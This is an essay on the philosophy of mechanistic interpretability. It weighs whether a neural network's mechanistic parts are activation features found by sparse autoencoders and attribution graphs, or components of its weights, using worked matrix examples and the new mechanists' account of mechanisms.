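# Activations or weights: what are the parts of a neural network mechanism?

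## Mechanisms, entities and activities, and what a neural network contains

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Its designers choose the layout of the layers, and an automated training procedure then sets the numbers, called weights, that determine what each layer does. A large network has billions of weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that people decide how a network learns but not what it learns. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out what a network has learned by looking inside it after training for the mechanisms behind its behaviour.

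To explain something by its mechanism is to describe its parts and what they do. Researchers disagree about whether to count a trained neural network's weights or its activations as the parts. The weights stay fixed after training. The activations are the numbers the network computes on the way from an input to an output, and they vary with the input.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe a case in which the choice between activations and weights comes up. CLIP is a model trained on internet images and their accompanying text to predict which text belongs to which image. Researchers found that they could fool it by sticking a written label on an object, so that it classified an apple labelled "phone" as a phone. They then looked inside the model and found units that respond to both images and written words, which made the mistake easy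 to explain and predict. The parts of the mechanism behind this mistake might be the activations that arise when CLIP processes the labelled apple. They might instead be the weighted connections that lead from the lettering to the classification, which were in place before CLIP received the image.

### What philosophers mean by a mechanism

The disagreement is partly about the word "mechanism", which has a careful definition in the philosophy of science. Around the turn of the century, a number of philosophers known as the new mechanists pointed out that biologists rarely explain things by citing laws of nature and constantly explain them by describing how they work. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gave the definition from which much of the later discussion starts. It defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of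 regular changes" from a set-up to an end state. Entities are the things that take part, and activities are what those things do. In the paper's first example, one nerve cell signals to another by releasing neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across the gap between the cells and bind to receptors on the far side, changing the voltage of the receiving cell.

Muscle contraction has the same structure, and the philosopher Marie Kaiser works through it at more length in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*. An electrical impulse reaches the muscle fibre. The sarcoplasmic reticulum, a compartment inside the cell that stores calcium, then releases calcium ions into the surrounding fluid. The ions bind to troponin molecules, which makes a neighbouring complex, tropomyosin, move off the sites it had been covering on the actin filament. The heads of another filament, myosin, can now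 bind to the actin, and the two filaments slide past each other.

The nouns in this story (reticulum, ions, troponin, filaments) name entities, and the verbs (releasing, binding, moving off, sliding) name activities. Kaiser distinguishes the two by how they relate to time. A calcium ion is wholly present at every moment it exists, whereas binding happens in stages, since the molecules collide before chemical bonds form. Metaphysicians call the first a continuant and the second an occurrent. Entities and activities also depend on each other. The reticulum can release calcium because its membrane contains the right kind of channels and pumps, so an entity's properties determine what it can do.

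Under this definition, a mechanism's entities and activities must also be organised. The entry on mechanistic explanation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with a sandpile and a mantle clock. The mass of the pile is the sum of the masses of its grains, and swapping any two grains would make no difference. The wheels of the clock are not interchangeable, and the clock keeps time only if each wheel is in its place and turns in step with the others. Machamer and colleagues also require continuity between the stages. If a diagram shows A leading to B and B leading to C, the arrows stand for activities, and an arrow for which nobody can name an activity is a gap in the explanation.

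Later authors found the 2000 definition too narrow. Some mechanisms work only once, or irregularly, so the word "regular" was dropped. Others had proposed that a mechanism must perform a function, which would exclude mechanisms that serve no purpose. Most new mechanists now accept Stuart Glennan's "minimal mechanism", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) presents alongside its rivals. In this version, a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of entities whose activities and interactions are "organized so as to be responsible for the phenomenon". "Responsible for" is deliberately loose. It covers both a chain of causes that ends in the phenomenon and parts that together make up the phenomenon, as the sliding filaments make up the contraction. Explanations of networks are mostly of the second kind, since people want to know what goes on inside the network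 while it turns an input into an output.

### The parts depend on the phenomenon

A mechanism is always a mechanism for a particular phenomenon, a truism among new mechanists that some of them call Glennan's Law. A muscle fibre has a mechanism for contracting and others for the other things it does, and each has different parts. We therefore can't find a mechanism's parts simply by looking for an object's natural boundaries. Kaiser observes that the mechanism for contraction includes neurotransmitters outside the fibre's membrane. It also excludes whatever inside the fibre makes no difference to contraction, so being inside the fibre is neither necessary nor sufficient for being part of the mechanism. Something is part of a mechanism because it is relevant to the phenomenon. Philosophers call this relation constitutive relevance, and they have not agreed on a test for it.

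Scientists choose which phenomenon to study for reasons of their own, but Kaiser thinks a realist can accept this without concluding that they also make up the parts of the mechanism. Once they have specified the phenomenon closely enough, what is relevant to it no longer depends on anyone's interests. In Kaiser's account, William Bechtel comes close to saying that scientists do make up the parts, since he holds that researchers impose the boundaries of mechanisms according to what they want to explain, rather than finding them in nature.

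The realist's reply seems right as far as it goes, and it helps us tell whether a dispute about networks is real. Two researchers who list different parts may not be contradicting each other, because one may be explaining why CLIP took this apple for a phone and the other how CLIP deals with lettering in general. They really disagree only if they are explaining the same phenomenon. Even then, the realist's reply guarantees only that there is a fact about which items are relevant, and leaves open what kind of thing those items are.

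### Dualists and monists

New mechanists also disagree about whether activities are a basic component of mechanisms. Machamer and colleagues call their position dualist because they hold that mechanisms contain both entities and activities, and that neither reduces to the other. They oppose philosophers who accept only things and their properties, as well as those who reduce things to processes. Glennan's early work is the usual example of a monist alternative. He described mechanisms as parts that interact, and by an interaction he meant only that a change in one part brings about a change in another. On this view, when the reticulum releases calcium, a channel goes from closed to open and some ions change location, and there is no additional activity of releasing.

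Dualists object that "brings about" is then a black box. They argue that the word "releasing" describes how the channel's opening led the ions to move, whereas a list of changed properties leaves this out. They add that scientists describe mechanisms with verbs and manipulate activities in their daily work. Kaiser is not persuaded that these arguments settle the question. A monist could describe the same laboratory work as studying objects and how their properties change, and a critic she cites replies that opening the black box is a job for experimental scientists and no special problem for monists. Glennan has since moved partway toward the dualists. He now speaks of activities and agrees that entities and activities always occur together in mechanisms, but he still denies that they are two distinct categories.

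For neural networks, the dispute matters less than a point both camps accept, which Machamer and colleagues put as "no activities without entities". For Glennan, an interaction consists of changes in the properties of parts, so there must be parts that have those properties. Dualists and monists will therefore both ask, about any change in a network, what is changing or doing something.

### From cells to networks

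Machamer and colleagues confined their analysis to neurobiology and molecular biology, and left open whether it fits other sciences. They note that a biologist can write an algorithm that represents how the order of bases in DNA determines the order of amino acids in a protein. The algorithm describes a mechanism in the cell, but when somebody writes it in a programming language and runs it on a machine, it becomes "an actual mechanism of a very different kind". By the same reasoning, a neural network would count as a mechanism while it is running, but not while it is only a file of weights on a disk, because the new mechanists don't count an inactive object as a mechanism.

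The transistors and voltages in a running network are parts of a lower-level mechanism. Mechanisms nest inside one another. For example, the opening of a sodium channel is part of the mechanism by which a nerve cell changes its voltage, which is in turn part of the mechanism by which the cell signals. Machamer and colleagues note that researchers in each field stop at a level they find unproblematic, and that neurobiologists seldom go on to quantum physics. People who study neural networks stop at the numbers and the arithmetic done with them.

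Kästner and Crook recommend that researchers treat complex networks as biologists treat organisms, and describe the organised activities of whatever pieces are relevant to the function. The pieces may be groups of connected units, or patterns spread over many units, and need not be the neurons that the programmers put there. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, agree that the field is looking for mechanisms in the philosophers' sense. They explain that the parts are hard to identify because the pieces visible in a network's design, such as its neurons and individual weights, often do not correspond to any one job.

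The field's own vocabulary doesn't settle the matter either. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, people use "mechanistic interpretability" in at least four ways, two of which have more to do with who did the research than with how. The strictest technical use of the word comes from causal modelling, where a mechanism is a function that turns some variables (the causes) into others (the effects). In a causal model, the activations would naturally be the variables and the arithmetic that leads from one set of them to the next would be the mechanism, whereas philosophers such as Machamer and colleagues want the mechanism to include the things as well as what they do. A reader who misses this difference can easily think two people disagree when they are only using different definitions.

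Early and late descriptions of the field's aim also differ. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to a series of articles that began in 2020, the first of which set out to understand neurons "in terms of their weights". By 2024, the organisers of a workshop on the subject described examining "the weights and activations". *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers still share no formal definition of a mechanistic description. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), different groups have tried to explain networks in terms of single neurons, directions in activation space, or, for networks that process a sequence step by step, trajectories through that space, all of which concern activations rather than weights.

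### Weights and activations in a small example

A layer uses its weights to do simple arithmetic. For example, a layer that receives two numbers and produces two has four weights, which can be written as a matrix, a square table with two rows. Let the matrix W have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The layer computes the first output by multiplying each input by the matching entry in the first row and adding the results. It computes the second output in the same way from the second row. So the first output is the sum of the two inputs, and the second output is the first input minus the second input.

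A run is one passage of an input through the network. The input (2, 0) gives (2, 2), and the input (0, 3) gives (3, −3). Both output activations differ between these two runs, but W is the same.

W also determines the output for every input that nobody has tried yet, because a matrix transforms a whole space. All possible pairs of inputs form a plane, which W flips over and stretches by a factor of about 1.41. The two runs show what happens to two points on this plane. In this sense, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a network's parameters (another word for its weights) implement an algorithm that takes in data and transforms the activations step by step to produce an output.

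A real network stacks many such layers and puts a further operation between them, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. Without some such operation, a single matrix could replace the whole stack. For example, two layers that both have the weights W would send (2, 0) to (2, 2) and then to (4, 0), and (0, 3) to (3, −3) and then to (0, 6), which just doubles the input. With the operation in between, (2, 0) still ends as (4, 0), but (0, 3) goes to (3, −3), then to (3, 0), and ends as (3, 3). Because the −3 has become 0, the second-layer weights that multiply it contribute nothing to the output. How much each weight contributes therefore varies with the input, even though the weights stay the same.

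The example also shows how the parts of a mechanism depend on the phenomenon being explained. If the question is why the first output of the single layer is always the sum of the inputs, only the first row of W and the first output number are relevant, and changing the second row would make no difference. If the question is why the second output is negative whenever the second input is larger than the first, the second row and the second output number are relevant. In both cases the phenomenon narrows the list of parts, but the list still includes both weights and activations.

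### Directions and superposition

The activations of a layer with two units are a pair of numbers, which one can draw as an arrow in a plane. For a layer with a thousand units, each run produces one arrow in a space of a thousand dimensions. Researchers call this activation space.

In the simplest case, each unit would stand for one thing, and early work on image networks did find units that seemed to stand for the colour red or a vertical edge. Williams and colleagues recount that this match between unit and meaning came into doubt as models grew larger. The small layer shows how it can fail. Its first unit has the value 2 when the input is (2, 0) and the value 3 when the input is (0, 3), so it responds to both inputs and its value alone doesn't show which one came in. The direction of the arrow does show this, because the first input number pushes the activations along (1, 1) and the second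 pushes them along (1, −1). To measure how far an activation goes in the direction (1, 1), we multiply the two pairs entry by entry, add the results, and divide by 2. This gives 2 for (2, 2) and 0 for (3, −3). The same measurement with (1, −1) gives 0 and 3.

This also works for mixtures. The input (2, 3) produces (5, −1). Neither output number matches a number in the input, but the two measurements return 2 and 3. An activation feature is a direction that researchers take to stand for one property of the input, together with how strongly it is present on a given run. Researchers also use "feature" for something in the world, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosophy of mind and call the feature inside the model the vehicle and the one in the world the content. An activation feature is a vehicle, and any claim about its content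 needs support.

A layer of a thousand units has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but language models seem to deal with far more properties than that. Many researchers therefore suppose that networks store features in superposition, which means that they use more directions than there are dimensions, and that these directions are almost at right angles to one another. As a result, features can interfere with one another. Suppose a layer of two units stores one property along the direction (1, 1), a second along (1, −1) and a third along (1, 0). When only the third property is present, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). When only the first two are present, each with strength 1, the activation is (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), so the activation alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

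The problem is less severe in spaces of many dimensions, which have room for a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions. These interfere with one another much less than three directions in a plane do. It is also less severe if only a few properties are present at a time, because an observer who sees (2, 0) then has reason to prefer the explanation that needs one property over the one that needs two. Neither of these is guaranteed. Superposition is a hypothesis about trained networks, and Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that a popular method for separating features assumes that features combine linearly and that few of them are active together.

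If the hypothesis is right, a network's parts are not already separated into units, so researchers have to divide the network to find them. This holds for the weights too, since a weight matrix W can be written as a sum of simpler matrices in more than one way. Researchers call any such way of splitting activations or weights into simpler pieces a decomposition. Weight components are the pieces that add up, exactly or nearly, to the weights.

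With these terms, the question about the apple has three possible answers. If the parts of the mechanism are activation features, we explain CLIP's mistake by identifying the direction in which the written label pushes the activations and describing what this leads to. If the parts are weight components, we identify the piece of the weights that responds to the lettering and passes the result on towards "phone". If both belong to the mechanism, we still have to say which is the entity and which is its activity.

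## The view that activation features are the parts

If activation features are the parts of a network's mechanism, then the weights are the connections between the parts. Williams and colleagues say a core working assumption of mechanistic interpretability is that networks are basically made of features. Chris Olah and colleagues used this view in the articles they began publishing in 2020 about InceptionV1, an image classifier. Kästner and Crook recount how the group explained the way the network detects curves. The group found neurons that respond to curves, then followed the weights leading into those neurons back towards the input. Neurons in early layers respond to small striped patches. These feed neurons that respond to lines and rough curves, which feed the curve detectors. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 weights. As a check, one of the researchers set the weights of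 a network by hand to copy the circuit, and its neurons responded to test images much as the originals did.

On this view, the curve detectors are parts in the way that ions and filaments are parts of a muscle, and each weight shows how strongly one neuron acts on another. Olah's group thought of a feature as a direction in activation space, but they could use single neurons as the nodes of their diagrams because enough neurons in InceptionV1 had a recognisable function. In language models, a neuron often responds to unrelated things, so drawing a circuit requires another way of finding the nodes.

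### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. They run the first network on a large amount of text and repeatedly record one layer's activations, each time as a list of numbers x. The autoencoder's encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds an offset and replaces negative numbers with zero, which gives a list of strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, with many more entries than x. The decoder has one direction dᵢ for each strength fᵢ and reconstructs x as the weighted sum x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, usually with a constant added.

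Training adjusts the encoder and the directions so as to make a number called the loss as small as possible, on average, over all the recorded activations. A common version is:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the strength of every active feature. It multiplies each strength by the length of the feature's direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. Researchers choose λ, and a larger value leaves fewer features active on each run but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

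In the two-unit layer from earlier, the activation (2, 0) could mean either one property with strength 2 or two others with strength 1 each. Both readings reconstruct the activation exactly, but the penalty is 2λ for the single property and about 2.83λ for the pair, since the pair's directions each have a length of about 1.41. Training therefore favours an encoder that detects the single property, which will be wrong whenever the pair was present.

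A sparse autoencoder can recover far more features than a layer has neurons. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza 2026) describes how Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained one on a 512-neuron layer of a small language model and obtained more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater who did not know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret. The team also had one language model write a short description of each feature and neuron, and another predict from the description when it would be active. These predictions were more accurate for the features.

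These features are so far only candidates for parts. A feature can be easy to interpret without being relevant to the phenomenon, and an autoencoder trained on one layer does not show how that layer's features affect later computation. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) classes sparse autoencoders as correlational, unlike methods that intervene on a network to find which pieces cause its behaviour.

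### Transcoders and attribution graphs

To get from a list of features to a mechanism, researchers need to know how features affect one another. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its attention layers move information between tokens, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information at each token. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, a running sum of activations that later layers read from.

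A transcoder is trained much like a sparse autoencoder, except that it reads what goes into an MLP layer and predicts what comes out. It can therefore take the layer's place. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the outputs of the MLP there and at every later layer. A feature's strength is zero unless what it reads exceeds a threshold. The reconstruction of a layer's output, ŷ, sums the contributions of all features at that layer and before it. The loss is again a reconstruction error plus a penalty:

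Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c‖dᵢ‖fᵢ)

The left-hand sum runs over the layers and the right-hand sum over all the features. Here dᵢ now stands for everything that feature i writes to any layer, and c is another number the researchers choose. Tanh rises with a feature's strength and then levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active features. Because each of these features reads one direction and writes others, it resembles a weight component more than a sparse autoencoder's feature does.

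Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer language model. In the largest, an average of 88 features were active per token. When they replaced all the MLP layers with it, the resulting "replacement model" predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. To exclude easy prompts, they used only ones that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence.

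A replacement that agrees with the original model half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so they correct it for each prompt. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one, and they hold the attention patterns, which determine where the model moves information from, at their values from the original run. The corrected model then matches the original exactly on that prompt. In this model, the effect of a feature s on a later feature t is simply fₛ × w, where fₛ is the strength of s on this run and w is the weight that connects them. If s has strength 4 and w is 0.5, then s contributes 2 to t, and t becomes active if the contributions it receives add up to more than its threshold.

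An attribution graph is a diagram of all these contributions for one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible next tokens, and its edges are the products fₛ × w. The graph keeps the circuit picture but uses better nodes. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and about 20% of the explained behaviour. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announces the release of a version of the tools for other people's models, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues have published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

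### A graph for a made-up acronym

Ameisen and colleagues explain their method with a graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Its three main paths start from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features active on "Digital" activate features that make the model more likely to write a D in the right position, and the other two words do the same for A and G. These letter features activate others that favour "DAG" as a whole, which in turn make that output more likely. Each group of features also affects the output directly. Another group is active in the middle of an acronym, which matters because the model has to continue the abbreviation and not repeat the N.

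The boxes in the published diagram are groups of features that the researchers put together by hand. For instance, three features are active on "Digital" and respond to the word in different cases and contexts. The researchers treat them as one because, for this prompt, it only matters that the word begins with D.

They then tested the graph on the original model. They took one group at a time, set every feature in it to the negative of its normal strength, and measured the other groups. Suppressing the features for a word suppressed the features for its initial letter. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened a group that favours "DA", as the graph predicts. The sizes of these effects make the graph look somewhat better than it is, because for each group the researchers chose the range of layers where the intervention reduced the output most.

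"National" has almost no role in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by influencing attention patterns, which their method does not explain. They do not report how much of this graph consists of errors, but they do report a completeness score for a graph of another acronym. The score roughly measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features rather than from errors or pruned nodes. It was 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 after the usual pruning to 55.

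Graphs for other prompts leave out the main part of the computation. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this prediction, but not that the model attended to it because it had followed "Aunt". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and estimate that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. So even a supporter of this view can claim to have found only some of the parts.

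### Features vary with the input, as the behaviour does

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". If the prompt mentions Oakland instead, it answers "Sacramento". The weights are the same in both runs, so they can't explain the difference by themselves. The activations do differ, and the graphs by Lindsey and colleagues explain the change in answer by showing active features for Texas in the first run and for California in the second.

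This argument doesn't apply to every phenomenon. The model's general ability to name state capitals is as constant as its weights, so the argument doesn't rule out weights as the parts that explain it. Defenders of activation features still have a good reply. Ameisen and colleagues tried to study the connections between features without reference to any prompt, and found that two features that are never active together can have a large weight between them. Such a weight has no effect on what the network does in practice. When they listed the strongest connections of a feature that favours the names of games, many led to unrelated concepts. More of the list made sense after they took into account how often the features were active together.

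So even for a general question, we can't tell which weights matter without looking at activations. But the corrected list is also flawed, because it gave prominence to some connections with tiny weights. And the reply shows only that weights are not enough to identify a mechanism, which someone who counts both weights and activations as parts would accept.

Inactive features cause a different difficulty. Lindsey's group found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and that features for well-known people or things suppress them. So the model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are off. An attribution graph normally shows only active features, so it omits these unless a researcher already suspects that they matter. A supporter of the view can still count a suppressed feature as a part, much as a biologist can count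 a closed ion channel, but then being active on a run can't be what makes something a part of the mechanism on that run.

### Changing a feature during a run

Researchers can reach into a run, change the strength of a feature and see what happens. Mueller and colleagues describe such experiments using causal mediation analysis, which treats whatever lies between an input and an output as a mediator. Suppose that a mediator z has the value z₁ when the network processes input x, and that m is some measure of the output. The indirect effect of setting z to another value z₂ is:

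m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

The word "do" means that the researcher sets the value instead of relying on an input to produce it. In the earlier two-layer example, the input (2, 3) gives the first-layer activation (5, −1), which is 2 along (1, 1) plus 3 along (1, −1). After the −1 becomes zero, the second layer turns (5, 0) into (5, 5). If we set the strength along (1, −1) to zero during the run, the activation is (2, 2) and the final output is (4, 0). The indirect effect on the second output number is 5 − 0 = 5.

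Lindsey and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on the Dallas prompt. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the features that prepare the model to name a capital. Suppressing the features for the word "capital" did the reverse. When they suppressed "Texas" and switched on the California features found with the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". There would be no reason for this swap to work if the Texas features merely accompanied the real cause of the answer. People who hold this view usually make the same argument to critics who suspect that features reflect patterns in the data and not in the network.

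An intervention on a feature can also be limited to a single token. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, the researchers found features for the rhyming word "rabbit" at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. They tried suppressing these features and adding one for "green" at different tokens, and the last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. Changing a weight, by contrast, normally affects every token of every run that uses it.

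The experiments don't always match the explanation this closely. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by working out the final digit and the approximate size of the sum on separate paths. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added the 9 to itself and kept the size about the same. But when they suppressed the features for the 9, it answered 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92. In a broader test in the 18-layer model, the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated well (0.72) with the effect of ablating the earlier feature. Interventions in the corrected replacement and the original model had reasonably similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The evidence that some features have the effects the graphs show is therefore strong for particular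 cases and weaker for long chains.

### Content

We can't tell from a list of weights what a network's activations stand for. The matrix W from earlier takes two numbers and outputs their sum and their difference. If the inputs are readings from two thermometers, the second output is a difference in temperature, and if they are income and spending, it is a surplus. W is the same in both cases. An explanation that leaves out what the activations stand for is of little use to someone who wants to know whether a model refused a request because it recognised a threat.

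The distinction Williams and colleagues draw between vehicle and content makes the argument more precise. Vehicles are the features inside the model, which affect other vehicles and eventually produce the output. Content is what the features stand for, and it explains why this sequence of effects makes sense as a way of doing the task. In the Dallas example, the vehicle is a group of directions in activation space, and its content is Texas. Researchers can be wrong about either one separately. Ameisen and colleagues admit that they mislabelled several features when they looked only at examples of text. In one case they had the right vehicle but took its content to be a sum ending in 5. Its responses to all two-digit additions showed that it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

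Philosophers disagree about whether a vehicle gets its content from what it responds to, what it leads the system to do, or how its relations to other vehicles mirror relations in the world. Williams and colleagues report an argument by Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that a state that carries information does not count as a belief unless the system uses it. On any of these accounts, an activation has no more content on its own than a weight does, so neither (3, −3) nor W is by itself about thermometers or money.

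The argument from content is still a good one, because activations change with the input and so are the natural candidates for representing that a particular input mentions Dallas. It is less convincing for information the network holds before any input arrives. Before it received the prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku must have contained something that makes "Texas" and "capital" lead to "Austin", and this arguably represents the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. Williams and colleagues report David Chalmers's point that talk of features tends to blur the difference between representing an object and representing a whole fact. Supporters of activation features need to say whether facts like the one about Austin have a vehicle, and if so where it is.

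### Variables as entities and functions as activities

The view also matches the way people write down causal models. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) define a mechanism as a pair (V, f). Citing the new mechanists' definition, they say that V corresponds to the entities and their properties, and f to the activities through which the entities evolve. They wrote this about mechanisms in general, as part of a proposal for AI systems that could discover scientific explanations, so applying it to a trained network is our own step. For the single layer, V would contain the two input numbers and the two output numbers, and f would be the rule that turns (a, b) into (a + b, a − b). The weights appear only inside f, as the numbers that specify the function. On this reading, the weights describe an activity but are neither entities nor activities themselves.

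This fit between the two vocabularies would explain why researchers draw features as boxes and weights as arrows. But a causal model represents how quantities depend on one another, and it need not specify which thing in the world has each quantity. For example, the calcium level in a muscle cell can be a variable, but the entities are the calcium ions. So the fit gives the view some support without proving that activation features are entities in the new mechanists' sense.

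The philosophers who have applied the idea of a mechanism to neural networks in detail are less strict about what the parts are. Kästner and Crook look for "epistemically relevant elements", robust patterns that underlie a system's behaviour and matter for what an investigator wants to know. Their main example is the whole curve circuit, with its neurons and its 50,000 weights, and they quote the researchers' remark that its algorithm "can be read off the weights". Rabiza comes closer to the activation view, saying that a network's entities are its vehicles and its activities are "the manipulations these vehicles undergo". The vehicles are medium-independent, meaning that it doesn't matter whether the hardware realises them in voltages or some other way. But Rabiza's list of entities in an image network also includes convolutional kernels, the small grids of weights that the network slides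 across a picture. So neither Rabiza nor Kästner and Crook clearly endorse the claim that only activations are parts.

### What does the transforming

Posner and colleagues describe a transformation that acts upon the entities, and Rabiza describes manipulations that the entities undergo. In the new mechanists' examples, the entities usually do something themselves, as when ions bind and channels open. But when the "Texas" features strengthen the "say Austin" features, the network multiplies the strengths of the "Texas" features by weights and adds up the results. If the features are the only entities, it is unclear what carries out the multiplication.

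A supporter might answer that features act on one another and that the weights only describe how, as a law of nature describes how strongly two masses attract. But the weights are specific to this network, training put them there, and changing them changes what the "Texas" features lead to. That makes them look more like part of the machinery than like a law.

Rabiza's own defence of networks as mechanisms raises the same difficulty. Some mechanists object that a network is only a mathematical description of a computation, with no physical parts. In reply, Rabiza quotes Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher of computation, who says we can explain what a Turing machine (an idealised computer) computes by the organised activities of its parts, even if nobody builds one. The parts Piccinini names are a tape, which stores letters, and a processing device, which moves along the tape and reads, erases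 and writes them. If activations are like the letters on the tape, defenders of the activation view have yet to say what corresponds to the device.

The connections in an attribution graph come from the transcoder and can differ from those in the network. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which asks for Denmark. Transcoders trained separately on each layer showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthening each other through several layers. The cross-layer transcoder did not show this interaction, because each of its features can write to many layers at once. They add that a transcoder could reproduce every activation in its training data perfectly and still have learned a different function from the network's, and that the difference would appear only on unfamiliar inputs. A complete record of the activations on the training data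 would therefore fit both functions.

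## The view that components of the weights are the parts

When two functions fit the same recorded activations, the network's weights determine which of them it computes. People who think that the parts of a mechanism are pieces of the weights see this as a good reason to look for the parts there. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as the results of computations that the weights perform together with the nonlinear operations between the network's layers.

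Supporters of this view also have practical reasons for it. A transcoder, the substitute for an MLP layer that attribution graphs rely on, has a different form from the layer it replaces, so someone who finds a mistake in its features can't easily tell which of the network's weights to change. It is also hard to use a transcoder to predict how the network will behave on text unlike the text already studied. A component of the weights consists of the same kind of numbers as the network, so removing or altering it gives another network with the same design.

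Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) began this line of work in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They reasoned that a network learns by changing its weights, so the weights are the natural place to look for mechanisms. All the weights, written in one long list, form a vector with as many dimensions as there are weights. Braun and colleagues propose that each mechanism is also a vector in this space. Suppose that a network uses a single mechanism to store the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved may belong to many neurons in several layers, but together they form one vector. When the network uses the fact, changing the weights along this vector changes the output. On any other input, we could remove the vector without changing the output.

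This example assumes that a network uses only some of its machinery on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues take this for granted, and say that otherwise nobody could divide a network into separate working units. The assumption is plausible because weights contribute nothing when a nonlinearity has set the number they multiply to zero, as in the earlier two-layer example, or when the activations have no component in the direction those weights respond to.

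### Reading and writing

A weight component is usually a rank-one matrix, which we can construct from two lists of numbers, v and u. When it receives an activation x, it multiplies x and v entry by entry, adds the results, and multiplies u by the total:

u vᵀ x = (v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + …) u

Researchers say that the component reads along v and writes along u. Its output always lies along u, and only the amount varies with the input.

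The matrix W from earlier, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), is the sum of two such components. One reads along (1, 0), which picks out the first input number, and writes along (1, 1). The other reads along (0, 1) and writes along (1, −1). For the input (2, 3), the components write (2, 2) and (3, −3), which add up to (5, −1). For the input (2, 0), the second component reads 0, so we could delete it without changing the output.

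W is also the sum of a component that reads along (1, 1) and writes along (1, 0), and one that reads along (1, −1) and writes along (0, 1). When the input is (2, 0), both of these components read 2, so we can't delete either. The first split lets us explain most runs with a single component if one of the two input numbers is usually zero, and the second split does if the numbers are usually equal or opposite, as in (3, 3) and (3, −3). So even if the parts are pieces of the weights, we can't choose between the splits without knowing what inputs the network normally receives.

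A decomposition may contain more components than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition.

### Four demands and a lookup table

Bushnaq and colleagues make four demands on a decomposition:

- The components add up to the network's weights.
- As few of them as possible are necessary on any one input.
- On that input, we can remove the others in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output.
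- Each component contains as little machinery as possible. Otherwise, we could call the whole network one component and say we had finished.

The demand for free removal is the least obvious, and they defend it with a counterexample. Suppose someone invents a separate component for every training input, each of which produces the network's output for its input on its own, and declares each one necessary only on that input. This person then adds one more component, equal to the original weights minus all the invented ones, and declares it unnecessary everywhere. The components add up to the weights, and only one is necessary on each input, but they amount to a lookup table. It can be built without looking inside the network, and we learn nothing from it about how the network finds its answers or what it will do with a new input.

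We can do the same thing to W on a small scale. With the first split, the input (2, 3) requires both components. We add a third component, which reads along (2/13, 3/13) and writes along (5, −1), and a fourth that is the exact negative of the third, so all four still add up to W. The third reads 4/13 + 9/13 = 1 and writes (5, −1), which is the correct output. Free removal rules out the seemingly simpler explanation that uses only the third component instead of the first two. The output is correct if we keep all four components or only the third, but if we keep the first and third, it is (2, 2) + (5, −1) = (7, 1), so the first component is not irrelevant to this input.

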